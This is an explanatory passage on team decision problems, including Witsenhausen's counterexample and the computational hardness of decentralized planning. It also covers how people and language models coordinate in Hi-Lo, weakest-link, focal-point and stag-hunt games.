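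De Waal and van Schuppen were interested in networks of computers, where each computer decides whether to run a task itself or send it to another machine. Tasks cannot be split, and solving the problem with fractions and then rounding may give a poor plan, because the best whole-number plan can be far from the best fractional one.

De Waal and van Schuppen replace convexity with *multimodularity*, a similar property for whole numbers, which the cost in this example has. In a two-member problem without uncertainty, an equilibrium of a multimodular cost is optimal if the team cannot lower the cost either by raising x by one and lowering y by one, or by doing the reverse. The equilibrium (2, −2) fails this test because the second move leads to (1, −1), which costs only 4. They extend the idea to two-member teams with three equally likely states, where each member confuses a different pair of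 states.

No comparable shortcut is known for finite choices in general. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) proved in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* that finding the team optimum is NP-hard even with two members, two actions each and losses of only 0 or 1. The difficulty comes from the number of signals. A member with two actions and 30 possible signals has 2³⁰ possible decision rules, about a billion.

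In *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis asked the closely related question of whether two agents who cannot communicate have rules that always lead to compatible decisions. This problem is easier if each agent has two options, because a computer can solve it efficiently by following chains of forced choices. For example, if agent 1 says yes to one signal, agent 2 might have to say no to another. The problem becomes NP-hard if even one agent has three options. So when each team member has two actions, it is easy to check whether zero cost is possible, but hard to find the lowest possible cost if it isn't.

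Tsitsiklis and Athans studied a case in which two sensors each send one bit to a central processor, which must decide which of two hypotheses is true. If the sensors' errors are independent under each hypothesis, the best rule for each sensor is to report 1 when its evidence passes some threshold. A sensor with n possible readings then has only n + 1 rules worth considering, and a computer can try every pair of rules. Without independence, finding the best pair is NP-hard, even if a single observer who saw both readings could always identify the true hypothesis.

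Tsitsiklis and Athans trace the difficulty to the loss of convexity. An equilibrium may be fairly easy to find, but no simple test shows whether it is optimal. The same problem can arise with continuous choices if the cost function is not convex. Worst-case results do not show that typical problems are hard, but Tsitsiklis and Athans still recommend looking for good approximate solutions. They also recommend letting members exchange messages even when they could manage without them, because the extra communication can greatly reduce computation.

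### Extending the theorem

Some teams particularly want to avoid very large losses. *A Decentralized Team Decision Problem with an Exponential Cost Criterion* (Speyer, Marcus and Krainak, 1980) studies teams that minimise the average of an exponential of a quadratic cost. The exponential of the cost can still be convex, but its average may be infinite. For example, if the factories do nothing, their cost is t², and the average of exp(θt²) is infinite when θ is 1/2 or more.

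This makes Radner's finiteness condition hard to check. Speyer and colleagues could verify it only when members were limited to straight-line rules, so they proved only that their solution was the best such rule. In one of their two-member examples, the members' responses to their signals doubled in strength as the weight on the unknown state rose from 0 to 2. At a weight of 3, no straight-line rule met all the conditions. In 1982 the same three researchers replaced the finiteness condition with weaker ones and extended Radner's results to exponential costs.

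In very large teams, the equilibrium condition becomes a weak test. Suppose 1,000 members should each choose 0 but all choose 1, and the team's loss is the average of their squared actions. One member who switches to 0 reduces the loss by only 0.001, although switching together would reduce it by 1. In an infinite team with an average loss, a change by any finite number of members typically has no effect, so even a very bad plan can be an equilibrium. Sanjari and Yüksel therefore start from the optimum for each finite team and prove that, under certain conditions, these solutions converge to an optimum for the infinite team. The usual proof that straight-line rules are optimal also does not automatically apply to infinite teams, and Mahajan, Martins and Yüksel (2013) give conditions under which the rules remain optimal.

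Whether a team problem is convex can also depend on who knows what. Yüksel and Saldi derive conditions for convexity that take account of the probabilities and the information as well as the cost function. Suppose two members choose actions between −1 and 1 and pay

a₁² + a₂² + 4za₁a₂,

where z is equally likely to be 1 or −1. This cost is not convex for either value of z. But if neither member knows z, the last term averages zero and the expected cost is a₁² + a₂², which is convex. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, and it is optimal.

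If member 1 learns z, the team can lower its cost to −2 by having member 2 always choose 1 and member 1 choose −z. Both members choosing 0 is still an equilibrium, however, because when one member chooses 0, the last term disappears and the other's best response is also 0. The old optimum is now a miscoordination equilibrium. It is fragile, because if member 2 moved even slightly away from 0, successive best responses would lower the cost to −2.

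## Witsenhausen's counterexample: when one member's action is another's information

Radner's theorem covers only *static* teams, in which no member's action affects what another member observes. In a *dynamic* team, an action can change what a later member sees. A team's *information structure* specifies who observes what and whether actions affect observations. Changing it can make the theorem's conclusion fail, even if the cost function stays simple. The standard example, from Witsenhausen's *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968), has two members who make one decision each, a quadratic cost and bell-curve noise.

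Some researchers had conjectured that straight-line rules are always optimal in such problems. Witsenhausen pointed out that the proof of their optimality applied only when a single station with perfect memory makes every decision. The two members could also be seen as one controller that acts, forgets what it saw and then acts again.

### Two controllers and one number

A number x₀, called the state, follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Controller 1 sees x₀ exactly and moves it by u₀, to x₁ = x₀ + u₀. Controller 2 sees only y, which is x₁ plus noise with standard deviation 1, and chooses u₁ to match x₁. The team's cost is

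k²E[u₀²] + E[(x₁ − u₁)²].

The usual values are k = 0.2 and σ = 5, so moving the state by one unit adds 0.04 to the cost, while missing it by one unit adds 1. If controller 1 does nothing, controller 2's best estimate is 25y/26 and the expected cost is 25/26, or about 0.962. If controller 1 always moves the state to zero, controller 2 makes no error, but the expected cost of the moves is 0.04 × 25 = 1.

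Suppose both use linear rules, x₁ = rx₀ and u₁ = sy. The expected cost is then

(1 − r)² + 25r²(1 − s)² + s².

If controller 2's rule is linear, controller 1 faces a quadratic cost for each value of x₀, and its best response is to keep the same fraction r = 1/(1 + 25(1 − s)²) of every state. If controller 1's rule is linear, x₁ and y have a joint normal distribution, so controller 2's best estimate of x₁ is linear in y, with slope s = 25r²/(1 + 25r²). A curved rule would do no better in either case, so any pair (r, s) that satisfies both equations is a Nash equilibrium even when curved rules are allowed.

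Three pairs satisfy them. In one, r and s are both 0.958, so controller 1 leaves the state almost alone. In another, both are 0.042, so controller 1 nearly cancels the state. Each of these pairs has a cost of exactly 0.96, the lowest of any linear pair. Several papers print 0.961852, which is slightly too high. The third pair, with r about 0.30 and s about 0.70, has a cost of 1.18. Controllers who start with linear rules and take turns best-responding never try a curved rule. They reach the first pair if r starts above 0.30 and the second if it starts below.

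### Moving the state to readable values

In Witsenhausen's alternative, controller 1 moves every positive state to 5 and every negative state to −5. The average squared move is 2σ²(1 − √(2/π)), or about 10.1, which adds 0.4042 to the cost. Controller 2 then only has to tell 5 from −5, and noise with standard deviation 1 is rarely large enough to confuse the two. The rule u₁ = 5 tanh(5y), which is close to 5 or −5 for almost every observation, adds only 0.00002. The total cost is 0.4043, less than half that of the best linear pair.

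Neither controller would make this change alone. The table gives the expected cost for each combination of rules, so lower is better.

| | Controller 2: u₁ = 0.958y | Controller 2: u₁ = 5 tanh(5y) |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller 1: x₁ = 0.958x₀** | 0.96 | 9.7 |
| **Controller 1: x₁ = 5 or −5** | 1.37 | 0.40 |

The linear pair is a miscoordination equilibrium, following the same pattern as in the 2-1-0 game. If controller 2 expects the state to follow an ordinary bell curve, it treats y as a noisy measurement and scales it down a little, so controller 1 gains nothing by making the state easy to read. If controller 2 expects 5 or −5 but controller 1 has barely changed the state, controller 2's estimates are badly wrong.

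Controller 1 has no separate channel to controller 2, but it can send a signal through its action, which affects what controller 2 observes. Control theorists call this *signaling*. Controller 2 doesn't need to know x₀, so controller 1 leaves most of its information about x₀ out of the signal to make x₁ easy to identify.

### Why convexity fails

The cost is a convex function of the two actions for any fixed x₀, as in the factory problem. But Radner's proof moves all the members' rules gradually towards a better plan while their signals stay the same. Here, changing controller 1's rule also changes y. Controller 2's action therefore depends on both rules, and with linear rules that action contains the product rs.

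Averaging the two best linear plans shows that the cost is not convex. Each plan has a cost of 0.96, so if the cost were convex, the average plan would have a cost of at most 0.96. The average plan, in which both controllers use a slope of 0.5, has a cost of 2.06. Even if controller 2 best-responds to r = 0.5, the cost is 1.11.

Witsenhausen also shows that when controller 2 best-responds, its expected squared error is 1 − I, where I is the *Fisher information* of y, a measure of how sharply the probability density of y rises and falls. If controller 1 does nothing, the density is one wide bell curve and I is only 1/26. If controller 1 moves the state to one of a few well-separated values, the density has narrow peaks and I is close to 1. Controller 1 therefore has to balance keeping its moves small against giving y a sharply peaked density. Li, Marden and Shamma, in *Learning Approaches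 to the Witsenhausen Counterexample From a View of Potential Games*, identify the −I term as the source of the non-convexity.

Linear rules can be optimal even when one controller can signal to the other. In *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, Bansal and Basar studied a family of two-stage problems that includes Witsenhausen's and found that linear rules are optimal when the cost contains no product of the two decisions. In Witsenhausen's problem, expanding the cost term (x₀ + u₀ − u₁)² gives the product −2u₀u₁. That product would disappear if controller 2 had to match the original state x₀ instead of x₁.

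Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved exactly which values of k and σ make linear rules optimal in Witsenhausen's own problem. If σ is at most 1/2, they are optimal however small k is. For larger σ, they are optimal only if k is at or above a threshold that approaches 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, so the penalty for moving the state would have to be about 98 times as large as in the usual example for linear rules to be optimal.

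Lu and Li credit Sanjoy Mitter and Anant Sahai with showing that strategies which round the state can beat the best linear pair by an arbitrarily large factor. When k = 0.01 and σ = 100, the best linear pair has a cost of 0.9999. If controller 1 instead rounds the state to the nearest multiple of 10, its average squared move is about 100/12, which contributes 0.0008 to the cost. Controller 2 rounds its observation the same way and is wrong only when the noise exceeds 5 in size, which adds about 0.00006. The total is less than a thousandth of the linear cost.

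Longer chains of controllers create further difficulties. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) studies chains in which each controller sees a noisy version of the state that the previous one produced. A controller in the middle has to read its predecessor's signal and send its own with a single action. The paper reports a three-controller case with three separate local minima, even when the first two controllers can use only linear rules.

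### The search for the best rule

Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists but could not find it. Once controller 1's rule is fixed, controller 2's best response is the average value of x₁ given y, so researchers have mostly searched for controller 1's rule. The table shows some of their progress at k = 0.2 and σ = 5.

| Year | Controller 1's rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Two values, ±5 | 0.4043 |
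| 1987 | Two values, ±3.99 | 0.3650 |
| 1999 | Four values | 0.190 |
| 2001 | Five sloped steps | 0.1701 |
| 2001 | Seven sloped steps | 0.167313 |
| 2009 | Seven sloped steps | 0.167079 |
| 2012 | Eight sloped steps | 0.166925 |
| 2014 | Ten sloped steps | 0.166923 |
| 2019 | Found point by point | 0.166897 |

More steps let controller 1 make smaller moves, but the steps are then closer together and harder to tell apart. The best rules put neighbouring steps roughly 6.7 units apart.

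The steps slope because controller 1 can save a little effort without making the state much harder for controller 2 to estimate. If controller 2's estimate is nearly constant at c across a step, controller 1's best response is to move x₀ to c + (x₀ − c)/26 instead of exactly to c. Wu and Verdú, in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, prove that the optimal rule is strictly increasing, which rules out flat steps.

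Li and colleagues obtained the 2009 result by turning the search into a common-payoff game. They divided the positive values of x₀ into 600 intervals and treated each interval as a player whose action is the value of x₁ to use there. Each player kept a running average of how well every possible action would have done against the others' past actions, with more weight on recent rounds. If another action had the best average, the player switched to it with probability 0.4 and otherwise kept its current action. This learning rule settles at a Nash equilibrium with probability 1. After about 850 rounds, the players' actions formed a staircase with seven main steps. For example, they moved every state between about 3.3 and 10 to a value between 6.47 and 6.70.

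Later searches improved on this equilibrium. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012) found the 2012 rule without assuming anything about its shape, in *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. In *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014) began with a highly random rule and gradually reduced the randomness, and the rule split into more and more steps as they did. Their method resembles the bonus for random play that can free learners from traps in the 2-1-0 game, but this bonus shrinks to zero, so the final rule is judged on the original cost. Going from eight steps to ten lowered their cost by only 0.0000003.

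A different approach, which solves equations for the best positions of the steps, gives a higher cost. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) obtains the seven values 0, ±6.15, ±12.8 and ±19.8, with a cost of 0.1712.

The lowest published cost appears to be 0.166897, reported in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019). Tseng's program improves each controller's action separately for each observation. It alternates between making small adjustments and trying the actions that the controller uses for nearby observations, which lets an action jump from one step to the next. Tseng describes the result as very close to the best controller known at the time, which Tseng and Ao Tang had found in 2017, so the record may be slightly lower.

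Nobody has proved that 0.166897 is the lowest possible cost. In *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, Grover, Park and Sahai (2010) proved lower bounds on the cost and gave strategies that stay within a constant factor of the optimum, a much weaker guarantee. Lu and Li's theorem also implies that no staircase with finitely many straight steps is exactly optimal. Below their threshold, the ratio x₁/x₀ under an optimal rule does not approach a limit as the state moves farther from zero. This rules out all *tame* functions, a technical class that includes every function with finitely many polynomial pieces. The best staircases may still be extremely close to optimal, because the theorem does not imply that tame rules must cost noticeably more.

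### When later members know what earlier ones knew

In 1972, Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu found a condition under which signaling is unnecessary. An information structure is *partially nested* if, whenever one member's action affects what another observes, the second member also knows everything the first knew when acting. Ho and Chu proved that linear rules are optimal for such teams when the costs are quadratic, the noise is Gaussian and actions affect observations linearly.

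The later member knows the earlier member's information and rule, so it can work out the earlier action and subtract that action's effect from its own observation. This leaves the observation it would have made if the earlier member had done nothing, which no action affects. The problem is now equivalent to a static team problem, so Radner's theorem applies.

Suppose manager 1 in the factory problem sees only the first forecast, while manager 2 sees both. The best rules are a₁ = y₁/6 and a₂ = y₁/12 + y₂/6, for an expected cost of 0.583. Now suppose manager 1's output distorts the second forecast, so manager 2 sees y₂ + a₁ instead of y₂. Manager 2 knows y₁, so it can work out a₁ and subtract it, and the expected cost is still 0.583. If manager 2 did not know y₁, the distortion would carry information about y₁, and manager 1 might have a reason to change a₁ to signal y₁ to manager 2.

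In Witsenhausen's problem, partial nesting would require controller 2 to know x₀. Controller 2 could then calculate x₁ exactly, so controller 1 would not need to move the state and the cost would be 0. Zhu and Başar show that the same holds for longer chains.

If controller 2 learned only the action u₀, the team would have no optimal plan. Controller 1 could move the state by a millionth of x₀, and controller 2 could multiply the move by a million to recover x₀. Smaller moves would bring the cost ever closer to 0, but with no move the signal would disappear and the cost would jump back to 0.96. Ho and Chu's condition avoids this by requiring members to pass on the information behind their actions. That requirement is demanding in practice, since members may be separate because they cannot share everything they see.

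### Planning from what everyone knows

Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis published a more widely applicable method in 2013. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the information that all members share. At each step, the coordinator gives every member a *prescription*, a rule for turning that member's private information into an action. The members don't need an actual coordinator, because each can work out the same prescriptions from the shared information.

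For example, suppose agent 1 sees the result of a fair coin toss and presses a left or right button. Agent 2 sees which button was pressed and guesses the result. The team earns 1 for a correct guess and loses 0.2 if agent 1 presses the right button. If agent 1 always presses left and agent 2 always guesses heads, the team earns 0.5 on average. Neither gains by changing alone, because agent 2 ignores the button and agent 1's choice of button doesn't depend on the toss.

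The coordinator sees the button but not the coin. It can tell agent 1 to press left for heads and right for tails. If agent 1 presses right, the coordinator knows that the coin landed tails and tells agent 2 to guess tails. The team now earns 0.9. The coordinator finds this plan because it chooses agent 1's whole rule, taking into account what each button will reveal under that rule. Players of the card game Hanabi rely on similar signaling conventions.

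The method turns the team problem into one with a single decision maker, the coordinator, who never forgets. The coordinator tracks the probabilities of the hidden facts, including what each member privately knows, and can plan backwards from the last step. All members must know how the problem works, remember the shared information and choose the same plan when several are equally good. The method helps most when members share a lot of information. For instance, if they tell one another everything after a delay of one step, each member's only private information is its latest observation.

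However, the coordinator chooses among rules, and there can be a huge number of them, as in static teams. In Witsenhausen's problem, the controllers share no observations, so the coordinator has to choose both rules without seeing any observations, which is the same as the original problem.

### How hard dynamic teams are

Computer scientists model dynamic teams as *decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes*, or Dec-POMDPs. At each step, every agent chooses an action based on its own past observations and actions. The joint action and chance then determine the shared reward, the next hidden state and each agent's next observation. Researchers often describe cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning tasks in this form.

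Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that deciding whether a Dec-POMDP with a finite number of steps has a joint policy with at least a given expected total reward is *NEXP-complete*, even with two agents. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either, whether or not P = NP. This is a worst-case result, and the problem can be much easier for teams with special information structures.

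The number of policies gives an idea of the difficulty. Suppose each agent has two actions and receives one of two observations after each step. Over five steps, an agent can act on 31 different observation histories, so it has 2³¹ deterministic policies, about two billion. Two agents have about 4.6 billion billion joint policies. A sixth step would square the number of joint policies and then multiply it by four.

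A single agent that saw all the observations could summarize them as probabilities for the hidden state and use those to choose its next action. With separate observations, each agent also has to consider what its teammates may have seen and how they will respond to it. If the agents could share every observation immediately and freely, they could plan as a single agent. Single-agent planning is still hard in general, but computer scientists believe it is easier than decentralized planning.

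## Coordination games played by people and by language models

Some planning problems for dynamic teams are too hard for any computer, but most people solve the 2-1-0 game at a glance. Philosophers and economists call it *Hi-Lo*, where Hi is action a and Lo is action b. According to *Testing team reasoning*, the little experimental evidence available confirms that virtually everyone plays Hi. Best-response reasoning does not explain this, because a player's best response depends on what they expect their partner to do. To form that expectation, the player must work out what the partner expects, which raises the same question again.

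### Why people choose Hi

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the principle of *payoff dominance*, under which rational players reject an equilibrium if another one is better for all of them. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* describes the principle as an axiom of rationality, and some critics consider this its weakness. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, object that choosing Hi maximises a player's payoff only if the partner is likely enough to choose Hi too, which the principle gives no reason to expect.

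Robert Sugden, Michael Bacharach and Natalie Gold, among others, developed a different answer, *team reasoning*. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", finds the best combination of strategies for the team, and carries out their own part of it. They don't begin with a belief about the partner's choice, so the regress never starts. Bacharach held that people reason this way only when they identify with the group. Hi is the rational choice for someone who does, but it is much less clear that rationality requires anyone to identify with a group.

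A third explanation, *level-k theory*, assumes that people best-respond individually but reason only a limited number of steps. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. For a level-1 player, Hi has an expected payoff of 1 and Lo has an expected payoff of 0.5, so the player chooses Hi, as do players at every higher level.

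Another way to choose between equilibria is to compare how risky they are. Suppose two players with two actions each receive A at one equilibrium, B at the other, and C or D if they mismatch. If both equilibria are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone always loses, A and B are both larger than C and D. Harsanyi and Selten compared the riskiness of two equilibria by multiplying the losses that each player would suffer by deviating alone. They called the equilibrium with the larger product *risk-dominant*. Here the products are

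(A − C)(A − D) and (B − C)(B − D).

If A is greater than B, each factor in the first product is larger than its counterpart in the second, so the better equilibrium is also the less risky one. Players who use level-k reasoning can still miss the better equilibrium if the two mismatches pay different amounts. For example, if the two matches pay 10 and 9 and the two mismatches pay 8 and 0, one of the two level-1 players would choose the worse equilibrium's action. When the mismatches pay the same, as in Hi-Lo, the better equilibrium's action is also the best response to a partner who tosses a coin, so every player above level 0 chooses it.

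Hi-Lo therefore cannot distinguish team reasoning from level-k reasoning. Experimenters need games with more actions.

### Experiments with identical payoffs

Bardsley and Ule used a game described by the economist Herbert Gintis. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If they choose the same number, both win that many units of money. Otherwise, both lose the larger of the two numbers. The team optimum is for both to choose 10. However, choosing 10 loses an average of 8 units against a partner who chooses at random, while choosing 2 or 3 loses only 5.2. Level-k players above level 0 should therefore choose 2 or 3. Gintis had suggested that team reasoning would fail badly.

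Of 44 participants in Amsterdam, 28 chose 10 when playing with a human partner, and only 7% chose 2 or 3. When a computer made the partner's choice at random, only six chose 10, so most people who chose 10 with a human partner evidently did not expect that partner to choose at random. Against a randomly drawn participant, choosing 10 would have won about 2.7 units on average, while every other number would have lost money.

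Bardsley and Ule then made the best number harder to find. In one version, matching on a prime number paid its full value and matching on any other number paid half, so the best choice was 7. Across three such versions, 44 of 90 participants chose the best number with a human partner. The same people also played with a partner whose number was chosen by a computer, which they knew would pick the best number for the team, and again 44 of 90 chose it. Much of the failure therefore seems to have come from difficulty with the arithmetic. Doubt about the partner played a smaller part. Of the 35 people who changed their number between the two conditions, 26 chose a lower one with a human partner.

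Team reasoning does much worse when the best plan looks unattractive. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, showed 126 students three circles labelled only with their payoffs. In one game, two players who chose the same circle earned €10 each for either of two circles and €9 each for the third, and players who chose different circles earned nothing. The two €10 circles differed only in position. If both players pick a €10 circle at random, they match half the time and earn €5 each on average, so the best plan is for both to choose the €9 circle.

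Only 13.5% of the students chose the third circle, which paid €9. If the experimenters had paired the students at random on this game, the students would have earned about €4 each on average. Yet because so many others chose a €10 circle, each student did better by choosing one too. When the third circle paid €11 instead, 96% chose it.

Level-k theory predicts the students' avoidance of the €9 circle, but it fails in other games from the same experiment. In one, the circles paid the two players €11 and €9, €9 and €11, or €10 each. Every level-k player above level 0 should choose an unequal circle, but 89% chose the equal one. Faillo and colleagues conclude that people use both level-k and team reasoning, depending partly on features of the game. They also consider a population in which some team reasoners aim for €10 without noticing that they can't agree on which circle to choose. More sophisticated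 team reasoners who expect this would also avoid the €9 circle.

Recent experience may also affect what people choose. Faillo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in Amsterdam and Nottingham in which some games had four options worth 10 and one worth 9. Large majorities in Amsterdam chose the 9, while participants in Nottingham chose all five about equally often. The researchers suspected that the other games in the Amsterdam sessions had taught people to look for the odd one out.

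### The weakest link

Groups can do much worse when each member pays for their own effort. In the best-known experiments, from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received

$0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort) + $0.60.

If everyone chooses an effort of 7, each player earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. Any common effort is an equilibrium, because working harder than the rest wastes effort and working less lowers everyone's payoff. All players rank these equilibria in the same order, but this is not a common-payoff game, because players earn different amounts when their efforts differ. If one player chooses 1 and another chooses 7, the first earns $0.70 and the second $0.10.

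*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) gives the results. The players could not communicate, and in most sessions they learned only the lowest effort after each round. Many players took part in several treatments, in the order shown.

| Group | Cost of each unit of effort | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 players | $0.10 | 72% reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
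| 14 to 16 players | Nothing | 96% reached effort 7 by the fifth round |
| 14 to 16 players | $0.10 again | 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds |
| Pairs, new partner each round | $0.10 | No clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner throughout | $0.10 | 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds |

To see why group size matters, suppose a player believes each of the others will independently choose 7 with probability p and otherwise choose 1. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if all the others choose 7 and $0.10 if any of them doesn't, while choosing 1 pays a certain $0.70. The player should choose 7 only if the chance that everyone else does is above one half, which requires p to be above 50% in a pair and above 95% in a group of 15.

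Crawford makes a similar point about learning. In a large group, one player who chooses low effort makes low effort the better choice for everyone else. In randomly matched pairs, that player affects only one partner per round, so high effort can survive until low effort becomes common. Players who keep the same partner can also choose high effort now to encourage the partner to do so later.

When effort was free, all players received equal payoffs, whatever each of them chose. Low effort could still be an equilibrium, because if two or more players are at the minimum, none of them can raise it alone. But choosing 7 cost nothing, and nearly everyone chose it. Even then, a single lower choice would keep the group from the best outcome. If 15 players each independently choose 7 with probability 96%, all of them do so only 54% of the time.

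A group can also make the payoffs identical by sharing the costs. Suppose everyone in a group of 15 receives the group's average payoff. A player who chooses 7 instead of 1 then bears only 4 cents of the extra 60-cent cost, and should choose 7 if p is above 78%, compared with 95% without sharing. This makes the good equilibrium easier to reach. The bad equilibrium remains, however, because a player who switches to 7 while everyone else chooses 1 still loses 4 cents.

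Van Huyck and colleagues also ran games in which the payoff depended on the group's median effort, which one player usually cannot change much. Players earned more when the median was high and lost money when their own effort was far from it. Groups of nine stayed above the lowest effort, and almost all settled at their first-round median, so their early choices largely determined how well they did later.

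### Bonuses and messages

Brandts and Cooper (2005), in *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, studied how a manager can help a group recover from coordination failure. Participants played employees in a weakest-link game, and without intervention they always ended up failing to coordinate. Managers could then raise the financial reward for coordinating, send messages, or do both.

Messages were more effective than changes in pay, and the best messages were simple. Brandts and Cooper report in the published version that successful managers asked for a specific, high level of effort, pointed out that everyone would benefit from it, and implied that the employees were paid well.

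The game that van Huyck and colleagues used shows why a bonus alone may do little. In a group of 15, doubling the reward for each unit of the group's minimum effort from $0.20 to $0.40 lowers the confidence a player needs in each of the others by less than five percentage points. The player still needs to think that each of them will choose 7 with probability above 91%. A message that everyone hears can instead raise each player's confidence in all the others at once.

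### Do language models find the same focal points?

Some common-payoff games have several equally good equilibria, so even a team reasoner needs something besides the payoffs to choose between them. People often use a *focal point*, an option that stands out to everyone. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place, the most common answer was Grand Central Station.

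Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the labelled questions from the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments. The options in one question were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. In one condition, two players both received the same reward if they chose the same option and nothing otherwise. In another, each player simply picked an option. The main comparison used open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, with 90 runs per question and three orders of the options.

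The researchers measured success with an index equal to the probability that two randomly drawn players choose the same option, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice gives an index of about 1, and perfect agreement on one of five options gives 5. In the table, each model column pools models from one family.

| | People | Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 (70B) | Qwen 2 and 2.5 (72B) |
|---|---|---|---|
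| Amsterdam, simply picking | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, trying to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, simply picking | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, trying to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

In the matching rows, the models coordinate about as well as people or better, but they agree almost as often when they have no reason to. People's choices are close to random when they simply pick, and in Nottingham their index rises by over 80% when they try to match, compared with 13% for Llama and 8% for Qwen. Much of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from similar habits, and only a little from adapting to the task.

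Shared habits help less when the partners are different. Aharon and colleagues found that models agreed substantially more within a family than across families. On the Nottingham questions, people clearly did better than groups of models from several families. People and models can also find different options salient. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people often chose 2000, while many models chose 1979, the only prime number. Asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people trying to match mostly chose Florida, while models tended to choose whichever option was listed first.

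*GT-HarmBench* (2026) also found that models mostly chose the first-listed option in simple coordination games. This convention works if both agents see the options in the same order, but if the orders differ, both agents can follow it and still choose different options.

Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and found no clear improvement with more reasoning. At higher settings, it often produced a more elaborate argument but still chose the first option. A better prompt could make a large difference. When the researchers told the models that they and their partner were from Nottingham, nearly all the models chose Saturday night on the question about times, for an index of 4.74 out of 5. The same approach did not help with the question about Florida. When prompted to choose the option most unlike the others on that question,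 the models agreed on Ontario, the only option outside the United States, so two models would match each other but not most human partners.

### Stag hunts and private risks

Many experiments on language models use the *stag hunt*, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both pursue it, while either can catch a hare alone. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a standard version. Both players earn 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt the hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. A player does better on average by hunting the stag only if the partner hunts it with probability above 2/3. In a riskier version, these four payoffs are 5, 3, 0 and 4, and the threshold is 3/4.

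The better equilibrium is riskier here because the hunters get different payoffs when their choices don't match. If the hunters in the standard version split everything they caught, each would get 1.5 after a mismatch, and the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/6. A model that hunts the hare may therefore be responding sensibly to the risk, so its choice is weak evidence about what it would do on a team with a shared payoff.

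The 2026 study found that models from different providers and generations still differ in how much they cooperate, though they have become more alike in competitive games. *GT-HarmBench* likewise reports that models vary widely in how often they choose the cooperative action in stag hunts, and that this frequently leads to coordination failures. In its games where both players want to match but each prefers a different option, the models matched in only 47% of cases without communication.

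*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes social chain-of-thought (SCoT), a prompting method in which a model predicts its partner's move before choosing its own. This significantly improved coordination in games of this second kind. Communication may also help. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) added a communication phase before each round of a four-player stag hunt and reports that it enabled cooperation.

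Messages and public records help only if they are accurate. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) corrupts the public information that model agents receive in a stag hunt. It separately records what each agent originally chose, what later agents saw, and whether enough players appeared to cooperate. Otherwise, an experimenter could mistake a false report for a decision to stop cooperating, because a corrupted record can make it look as if some agents did not choose the stag when all of them did.

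### Teams of models with one task

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) compared how models play games with how well they work together. It tested 41 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.6, Llama 3.3 and GPT-oss-20B. In its weakest-link game, ten players each chose an effort from 0 to 10 and received twice the group's lowest effort, minus their own effort. Each game lasted five rounds, and the researchers ran 50 simulations of each model.

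Play was close to the joint optimum 64% of the time, whereas most members of the large human groups ended at the lowest effort. A player choosing between 10 and 0 in this game should choose 10 only if each of the other nine has more than about a 93% chance of doing the same. The comparison with people is loose, however, because players based on one model are likely to make similar choices, and the human groups were larger and could play for up to ten rounds.

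The models did far worse when their interests conflicted. In a game where players take resources from a common pool, each player gains by taking as much as possible, but all do best if nobody takes anything. The models came close to this joint optimum only 0.5% of the time. Their success in the weakest-link game is therefore not a sign that they cooperate in general.

Across all six games in the study, larger models came closer to the joint optimum. Asking a model to reason step by step made no clear difference, but asking it to think about the other players helped a little, moving play 0.035 closer to the joint optimum on a scale from 0 (the joint optimum) to 1 (the equilibrium for self-interested players). Scores on MATH-500, a test of mathematical ability, had no clear relationship with cooperation after controlling for model size and the other factors.

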